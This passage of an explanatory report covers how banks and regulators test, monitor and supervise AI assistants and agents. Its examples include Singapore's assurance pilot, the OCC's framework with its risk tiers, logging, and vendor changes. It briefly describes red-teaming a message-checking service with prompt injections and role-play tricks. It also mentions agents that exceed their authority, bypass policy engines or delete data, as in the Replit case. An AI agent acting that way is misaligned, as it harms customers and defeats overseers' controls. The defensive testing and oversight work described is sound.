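The other four were a staff chatbot at the bank UOB, tested by PwC; an assistant at Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency, tested by Knovel; an investment tool at an unnamed wealth manager, tested by LatticeFlow; and a tool at the drug company MSD, tested by Resaro. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists the MSD tool as writing clinical study reports.

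IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot provides evidence about how organisations test, but not about how safe their products were or which tests found the most faults. It also provides little evidence about agents, because only three of the 17 applications used a language model to direct a series of steps.

Participants most often struggled to find suitable test data, a problem they reported for 13 applications. Standard benchmarks contained no questions about an organisation's own documents, and Changi General Hospital's historical records needed new labels before software could use them. Five applications had problems with technical access or speed, and five with confidentiality. For four, the testers couldn't see enough of what happened inside the application, and for another four they needed access to experts. For three, they struggled to get repeatable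 results.

Deciding what to test took so long that little time remained for testing. Most testers ran a few hundred cases, though PRISM Eval and Verify AI ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many teams spent 50 to 100 hours in total, over two to four weeks.

Choosing a metric was also difficult because, according to the report, one "faithfulness" score may measure whether the source supports an answer, while another measures only whether the source contradicts it. The bank assistant's invented rule about wages arriving within 24 hours would fail the first test and pass the second.

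At Changi General Hospital, SoftServe tested the stages of the application as well as its final output. It compared the facts the model extracted from medical reports with facts an expert had confirmed. It then used ordinary code to work out what the medical guideline recommends for those facts. Such tests help show whether a wrong recommendation arose because the model misread the report or misapplied the guideline. They also reduced the need for a model judge, which testers used for 13 or 14 of the 17 applications (the report gives both figures).

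Advai's tests of CheckMate, a service that people use to check suspicious messages, show why general attacks aren't enough. The testers began with 300 samples from one public collection of prompt injections and 100 from another, then wrote 386 prompts of their own with tricks such as role play and doctored content. According to IMDA, the tailored prompts were essential for finding weaknesses specific to this kind of service.

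### From the pilot to a standard

IMDA drew on the pilot for its Starter Kit, published in January 2026. The kit covers hallucination, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. It advises organisations to set a passing mark before seeing results and to document the reasons for any later change. For severe or illegal harms, it allows no failures on a benchmark, though it acknowledges that a system with a perfect score may still fail in unusual cases.

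Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 test prompts and a default passing mark of 95% safe responses. A single failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialist advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score. For the bank, a curt reply could count towards the 5% of failures allowed, but showing one customer another's balance should fail the whole test.

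The kit leaves detailed methods for testing agents to future work. Singapore made the pilot a permanent programme in July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The programme's newer projects include a hiring agent and an accounting product that uses autonomous agents, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*.

AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that pilot participants also asked for a scheme to accredit testers and for standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia describes a later Singapore testing standard that builds on the kit and aims to make results reproducible and comparable.

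### A language model that screens for sanctions

Banks can sometimes avoid most of these difficulties by asking a language model a narrow question, as in sanctions screening. Their software compares customers and payments with official lists of sanctioned people and companies, and raises an alert whenever two names are similar. Many alerts concern innocent people, so staff spend much of their time clearing them.

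*Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management*, a paper by Maheshwari in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, describes how to validate a language model that reduces these alerts. It starts from the 2011 US guidance, which SR 26-2 has since replaced, and adds measures of prompt variance, stability and agreement with people. A validator could test prompt variance by rewording the instructions and counting how many decisions change, stability by repeating the same instructions, and agreement by comparing the decisions with those of experienced analysts. Maheshwari concludes that the model improved precision and made decisions easier to audit under existing governance.

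A separate study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, found that, on average, language models produced 92% fewer false alarms than the best conventional name-matching method and raised the detection rate by 11%. But they were more than 10,000 times slower, so the study proposes sending them only the uncertain cases.

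When a bank uses a model to decide whether to clear alerts, each answer is either right or wrong, as when a model sorts messages into categories. A held-out sample therefore works almost as well for testing the model as it does for testing a credit score. If the model also writes a reason for clearing each alert, the bank needs people or a calibrated judge to check the reasons.

### When to test again

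Any change to the system can make all these results out of date, which is a good reason to automate the tests rather than skip them. The pilot's participants spent most of their time deciding what to test and how, and a bank can reuse most of that work for the next version.

IMDA recommends running a smaller set of tests at regular intervals, adding test cases when user feedback reveals a gap, and repeating the original tests after significant changes to the model, system prompt, design or connected systems.

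| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A line in the system prompt | All scenarios, because a fix for one problem can cause another |
| A new fee schedule | Every question that depends on it, after staff update the expected answers, and whether the search still finds the old schedule |
| A new tool or wider permissions | All scenarios with tool calls, the policy engine by itself, and injections in any text that the tool returns |
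| A new vendor model | Everything, including red teaming, each control by itself and the judge's calibration |
| A new screen or threshold | Labelled harmful and harmless messages, then all scenarios to look for wrongful blocks |
| A new judge or new instructions for it | The judge's calibration, then old conversations so that scores remain comparable |
| No known change | A small fixed set every week |

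The weekly set can reveal a change that the vendor did not announce. The bank should also ask the vendor for a fixed model version and for notice before that version is withdrawn, so that the bank can test the replacement first. Between tests, the bank has to rely on monitoring live conversations.

A lower score after a change doesn't always mean the system got worse. Suppose the assistant passes 285 of 300 scenarios before an update and 279 afterwards. The drop from 95% to 93% is about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The bank can rerun each newly failed scenario ten times on both versions. If the old version passes one of them all ten times and the new version passes it only twice, the update has almost certainly broken something, even though the overall scores are nearly the same.

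## How do organisations combine these controls, and what do supervisors examine?

A bank has to match its controls to each AI tool, because few banks could afford to put screens, policy engines, approval queues and weekly tests around every tool they use, and not every tool needs every control. A tool that corrects the grammar of internal memos, for example, needs no refund cap. The bank also has to keep checking the controls after launch and be able to show an outsider that they work. For a national bank in the US, that outsider is an examiner from the OCC.

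### A framework for examiners

The OCC's November framework, issued as Bulletin 2026-54, sets out what its examiners may consider. Its title is *Super Intelligence*, a term the OCC took from an executive order published in October. The OCC uses it for everything US law had called artificial intelligence, so the term covers the bank's fee assistant. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and says that a person reviewed and approved the text.

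The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance on models (SR 26-2) left out. The OCC wants examiners to look at how AI adds to risks that banks already manage, such as credit, compliance and operational risk, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk.

The framework creates no new requirements. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that examiners may refer to it in upcoming examinations. Guidance can also count legally as a rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reached that conclusion about the 2011 model guidance, according to American Banker's *Regulators'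 guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article about SR 26-2.

But examiners can now turn fewer concerns into formal demands. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that, since 2 November, examiners have needed either an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk to issue a "matter requiring attention". A departure from the framework is not enough on its own. A bank whose assistant gives customers false information about fees may have broken consumer law. But if the assistant's only problem is poor logs and it can refund no more than $5,000 a day, an examiner can raise the problem but may lack grounds for a formal finding.

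The framework has sixteen components, grouped under six pillars. The last column of the table applies each pillar to the fee assistant.

| Pillar | What it covers | What the bank could show |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may take | A written limit of one overdraft refund a year, of at most $50 |
| Risk | The consequences of a wrong output or action | An estimate of the harm from false fee statements and wrong refunds |
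| Control | Measures that prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Results from sending forbidden requests to the policy engine |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named owner, and someone on duty who can switch it off |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | A practised shutdown, with staff ready to take over |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Recent tests, audit reports and usable logs |

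Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes the OCC's suggestion that banks state a system's purpose "in terms that can be tested". "Helps customers with fees" is too vague to test, but software can check every refund against "Refunds overdraft fees of up to $50 to the account that paid them". The OCC adds that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result seems reasonable. For example, if an assistant approved only for overdraft refunds refunded a credit card late fee, the bank might have agreed to it, but the refund would still show that the assistant's limits don't hold.

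### Four tiers of risk

The framework's main principle is that controls may need to be stricter when failure or misuse could do more harm, even if the technology is simple. The OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists the factors that examiners may consider:

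- how serious a wrong decision or action would be, and whether the bank could reverse it;
- the possible effect on customers, finances, compliance or operations;
- how autonomous the system is and what its permissions allow;
- how sensitive its data is;
- whether people can explain or trace its outputs;
- where it comes from, including any outside models or services.

Explainability can have a legal purpose. A US lender that turns down an applicant generally has to send a notice giving the reasons. According to Legal 500, the explainability factor covers whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for that notice.

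Crowell & Moring's summary gives the four tiers as follows.

| Tier | Typical features | The OCC's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly with partial or full autonomy; hard to reverse; high impact | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds; market access |
| 2, high | Acts directly or carries great weight in a decision; a person monitors it and can intervene | AI-assisted underwriting; customer messages initiated by an agent; handling of money-laundering alerts; coding help that changes internal code or data access |
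| 3, moderate | Supports decisions; a person must approve; limited sensitive data; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; research |
| 4, low | No customer or financial data; no direct action; a person is fully in control | Internal productivity tools; general coding help; employees' general questions |

Coding assistants appear in both Tier 2 and Tier 4, so a tool's tier can't be determined from its name. An agent that suggests a function to a programmer can do little harm by itself, but one with write access to a live database could cause a deletion like the one at Replit.

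### Three versions of the fee assistant

The framework has no mandatory scoring formula and assigns no fixed controls to a tier, according to the National Law Review, so a bank has to use its own judgement for both.

Suppose the first version only drafts replies. An employee opens a complaint, the tool writes an answer from the fee schedule and the customer's transactions, and the employee corrects and sends it. This version fits Tier 3 best. It would be in Tier 4 if it answered only general questions and had no access to customer accounts.

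The second version answers customers directly, and nobody checks an answer before the customer reads it. This puts it in Tier 2, although "agent-initiated" in the OCC's example could refer only to conversations that the agent starts.

The third version also refunds fees and is the hardest to assign to a tier. It moves money by itself, like the autonomous payment agent in Tier 1, but a $35 credit to a customer's own account is small and the bank can reverse it. Tier 2 seems defensible given the limits in the policy engine. If the assistant could send money to other banks, it would belong in Tier 1.

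| Version | Likely tier | Controls it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts for staff | 3 | Current, approved documents; grounding checks; read-only access to the customer's record; an employee who checks each draft |
| Answers customers | 2 | Also input and output screens; fees inserted by ordinary code; a hand-over to staff; live monitoring; a notice that it is AI |
| Refunds fees | 2 or 1 | Also a policy engine; the assistant's own narrow credentials; refund caps; approval of exceptions; a tested shutdown and a way to reverse refunds |

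The OCC suggests that a tool approved for internal research may need another review before it is used with customers. The bank should likewise review its assistant again when it moves from one row to the next, even if the model and most of the code stay the same. Some banks may decide to stop at the second row. Mayer Brown gives the example of a contract that lets a service agent answer account questions and book appointments but prohibits it from waiving fees or issuing refunds.

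One difficulty with the tiers is that human oversight helps determine a system's tier, so this control can lower the system's rating and justify fewer controls. The first version is in Tier 3 because an employee must approve each draft, but if employees send drafts without reading them, the tool is in effect answering customers directly. Crowell & Moring report that the OCC warns against reducing a person's role to "a nominal click", and the low refusal rates in experiments on approval suggest that this happens easily.

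The bank can deal with this by rating each system twice, first as if its controls had failed and then with them working. Risk managers call the results inherent and residual risk. A large gap between the two shows which controls the bank depends on and should test most often. For the third version, that would be the policy engine.

### Records that can reconstruct an answer

After launch, the bank must be able to find out why the assistant gave a particular answer or refund. Asking it the same question again may not help, because its answers vary and the vendor may have changed the model since.

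The National Law Review advises keeping the inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and system changes behind any material output or action. Suppose a customer complains that the assistant promised there was no fee for an overdraft of up to $50, when the limit is $5. A complete record would contain:

1. her messages, and the versions of the model and system prompt in use that day;
2. each document that the search retrieved, with its date;
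3. every tool call and its result;
4. the scores from the screens and the decisions of the policy engine;
5. any employee's approval, and what the approval screen showed;
6. the answer she received.

If the record shows that the search retrieved the 2024 leaflet, the bank needs to fix its search. If the record shows that the model had the current fee schedule in its context and still wrote $50, the bank needs a better grounding check. The bank couldn't tell these cases apart if it had kept only the final answer.

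Logs can also reveal actions that bypassed a control. Each night, software can check every refund in the ledger against the approvals in the policy engine's log. A refund with no approval means the assistant, or something using its credentials, has reached the payment software without going through the policy engine.

These records are a privacy risk because they contain what customers typed. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists prompts, outputs and logs among the new data a bank may need to govern. The bank should remove card numbers before it stores a conversation, limit who can read the logs and set a date for deleting them. If it deletes them too soon, it can't investigate a complaint that arrives months later.

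### Sampling live conversations

Morrison Foerster also report that monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring each of these requires a different sample.

Suppose the assistant has 10,000 conversations a day and staff can read 300. A random sample of 300 gives a fair estimate of how often ordinary answers are wrong. But a failure that happens once a day has only a 3% chance of being in that day's sample, so staff would take about 33 days on average to see one. They would find it sooner by reading the conversations most likely to contain it, such as those that led to a complaint or a refund close to the limit, or those where the assistant gave an amount that isn't in the fee schedule.

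A sample chosen this way exaggerates the overall error rate, but the bank can correct for that. It divides the conversations into groups, estimates the error rate in each and weights each rate by the group's size:

overall rate = Σ (Nₕ / N) × pₕ

where Nₕ is the number of conversations in group h, N is the total and pₕ is the share of wrong answers in the sample from that group. Suppose rules flag 500 of the 10,000 conversations as suspicious. Staff read 100 of these and find 20 with errors, then read 200 of the other 9,500 and find 2. Simply adding the samples gives 22 errors in 300 conversations, or 7.3%. The weighted rate is (500 × 20% + 9,500 × 1%) / 10,000, or just under 2%. Even this is uncertain, because 2 errors in 200 are compatible with a true rate between roughly 0.3% and 3.6% in the larger group.

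### Failures without an outage

Bank technicians usually watch for servers that go down or respond slowly. According to an article in the National Law Review, the OCC recognises that an AI system may take harmful actions while still running normally in the technical sense. An assistant that refunds every fee customers ask about responds quickly and produces no error messages, so the bank needs alerts based on what the assistant does.

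Suppose it normally grants an average of five refunds an hour. If refunds arrive independently at a constant rate, an alert set at 14 refunds in an hour would go off by chance in about 0.07% of hours, or six times a year, which is a tolerable number of false alarms. If ten customers a minute started using a phrase that triggers refunds, the alert would go off within two minutes, long before the daily cap stopped them. Real refunds cluster around paydays, so the bank would need higher thresholds on those days.

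The alert can trigger a circuit breaker, which is software that automatically suspends a function when a measure crosses a limit. Here it could switch off the refund tool while the assistant continues to answer questions and employees handle refund requests. A full shutdown is better if nobody knows what is wrong.

The bank's plan for security incidents may not cover such a failure. Another article in the National Law Review points out that an agent can disclose a customer's data, change records or carry out unauthorised transactions without any break-in or outage. It recommends procedures for suspending agents, revoking their access, preserving prompts and logs, reversing their actions and keeping the service going by other means. The bank should save the logs before it restores an earlier version of the system, since restoring could erase the evidence.

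### Putting customers right

Correcting the system does not compensate the people it has already harmed. Legal 500 reports that banks may respond to what the OCC calls a "misfire" by identifying everyone affected, assessing the harm to each person and independently verifying that they have completed the remedy.

Suppose the expired leaflet was in the assistant's search index for three weeks and twelve customers complained. According to the log, the search retrieved the leaflet in 1,200 conversations, and the assistant stated the $50 limit in 300 of them, each with a different customer. Of those 300 customers, 80 later paid a $35 fee on an overdraft between the real limit and the false one. Refunding all 80 would cost the bank $2,800, whereas refunding only those who complained would cost at most $420. The other 220 customers should at least receive a correction.

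Some of the 80 will already have had a refund this year, so the policy engine would block another. Staff therefore need a separate, authorised way to pay them. Afterwards, someone outside the assistant's team should compare the list of 80 with the ledger.

### When the vendor changes the model

Retesting can detect a change in the vendor's model, but it helps only if the bank knows when to test and still has an alternative if the new model performs poorly. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says that, under the OCC's framework, a single validation may not be enough when models, prompts or third-party components change.

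The change may come from a company the bank has never dealt with. Many banks buy customer service software from a firm that rents a model from an AI developer. The National Law Review calls the developer a fourth party and notes that a bank may depend on one without having a contract with it or even knowing about it. The bank remains accountable for what happens to its customers.

The model answering a user can also change during a conversation. For example, some of Anthropic's products pass a flagged request to an older model. The bank's log therefore needs to record which model produced each answer, not just which one the bank chose.

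A contract can help with much of this if the bank asks for notice of changes, the names of subcontractors, prompt reports of incidents, the right to test a new version before it goes live and time to move elsewhere. A small bank may have little power to get these terms from a large vendor. It can still use its own policy engine to limit what the model may do, because the engine works the same way whichever model writes the requests.

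The bank also needs a fallback that won't fail at the same time as its main system. If its second supplier uses the same underlying model as the first, a fault in that model will affect both suppliers. A static page of fees and a team of employees are less convenient, but the fault won't affect them.

Other people's agents are harder to control because the bank has no contract with the companies that make them. A customer may use her own agent to request a refund or make a payment. Crowell & Moring say banks should consider how to identify these agents, limit their transactions and revoke their access. Under US rules on electronic transfers, it is not always clear whether a customer authorised a disputed payment made by her agent. The answer depends on factors such as her instructions and how the agent got access, so good records matter here too.

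### What supervisors ask

Two Reuters reports, both based on unnamed sources, describe what US regulators were asking banks before the framework came out. In June, according to CNA, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were using routine examinations to ask banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked whether the banks had kill switches, who had the authority to use them, whether vendors' subcontractors met the banks' standards, and how a bank would leave a vendor after a safety breach.

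By October the regulators were asking more specifically about agents. The Khaleej Times reports that the two agencies and the FDIC asked what prevents an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people remain involved in key decisions and whether the bank can trace an agent's decisions. They also asked about models developed in China and agents used in cyber defence. The regulators were still gathering information and were not telling banks what to do.

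Supervisors in Europe were more concerned with recovery. The European Central Bank gave euro zone banks until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled cyber threats. They also had to map their dependence on AI and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. One source said some firms still had significant gaps.

These reports show what regulators ask but include little about how banks answer. A bank can truthfully answer "yes" to most of the questions by showing that it has bought or written a control, even if the control doesn't work. The table gives examples of the difference between having a control and showing that it works.

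| Question | Evidence that the bank has the control | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Can you shut the agent down? | A documented kill switch | A timed drill in which every one of the agent's calls stopped |
| What keeps it within its authority? | A policy engine in the design documents | Forbidden requests sent by every known route, with none carried out |
| Do people approve key decisions? | A file of approvals | The share of planted bad requests that reviewers refused |
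| Can you trace its decisions? | Stored logs | An auditor who reconstructs randomly chosen refunds from them |
| Can you leave the vendor? | An exit clause | A day of normal business on the fallback |

### Other frameworks

Banks and other organisations can also draw on several general frameworks. Singapore's IMDA published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) applies the agency's general framework for AI risk to generative systems. In 2025 NIST also proposed control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes one top-ten list of risks for language-model applications (2025 edition) and another for agentic applications (2026).

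| Framework | What it adds | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's agentic framework | Advice on limiting an agent's powers in advance, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls and preparing users | Organisations that deploy agents |
| NIST profile | Twelve risks, such as false output and harmful bias, with more than 200 suggested actions | Risk and governance teams |
| NIST overlays | Selections from an existing catalogue of security controls | Security teams, especially those that already use the catalogue |
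| OWASP language-model list | Common weaknesses, such as prompt injection and "excessive agency" | Developers and security testers |
| OWASP agentic list | Weaknesses of agents, such as hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory | The same groups |

None of these documents is binding by itself, though a customer or regulator can require an organisation to follow one. They also cover different subjects. A developer of the fee assistant could use OWASP's lists to decide what to attack in a test, but a bank's board couldn't use them to decide who should be accountable for the assistant. The OCC's framework covers accountability but leaves the technical design to the bank.

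The US Treasury's framework for banks is far more detailed. According to FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook*, it begins with a questionnaire that places a bank at one of four stages of AI adoption, which have 21, 126, 193 and 230 control objectives respectively. This gives a bank a concrete list to work through, which the OCC's framework deliberately does not. But the Treasury's list depends on the stage of the whole bank, whereas the OCC's tiers apply to each use. A bank with a single AI tool might be placed at an early stage even if that tool can move money, so it would still need to assess the tool separately.

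### Agents in production

There is little independent evidence about the controls organisations actually use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 deployments in depth. It found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, 70% relied on prompting existing models rather than retraining them, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. Keeping tasks short is itself a control, because an agent that stops after a few steps has fewer chances to build on an early mistake. However, the study did not compare harm with and without such limits, and its survey respondents may not be typical of everyone who runs agents.

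The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which academic researchers published in 2026, examined what developers disclose about 30 prominent agents. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Some of these developers may have run thorough tests and kept the results private. A bank that buys such an agent can ask for the results under a confidentiality agreement, but it would still have to test the agent with its own tools, documents and refund limits.
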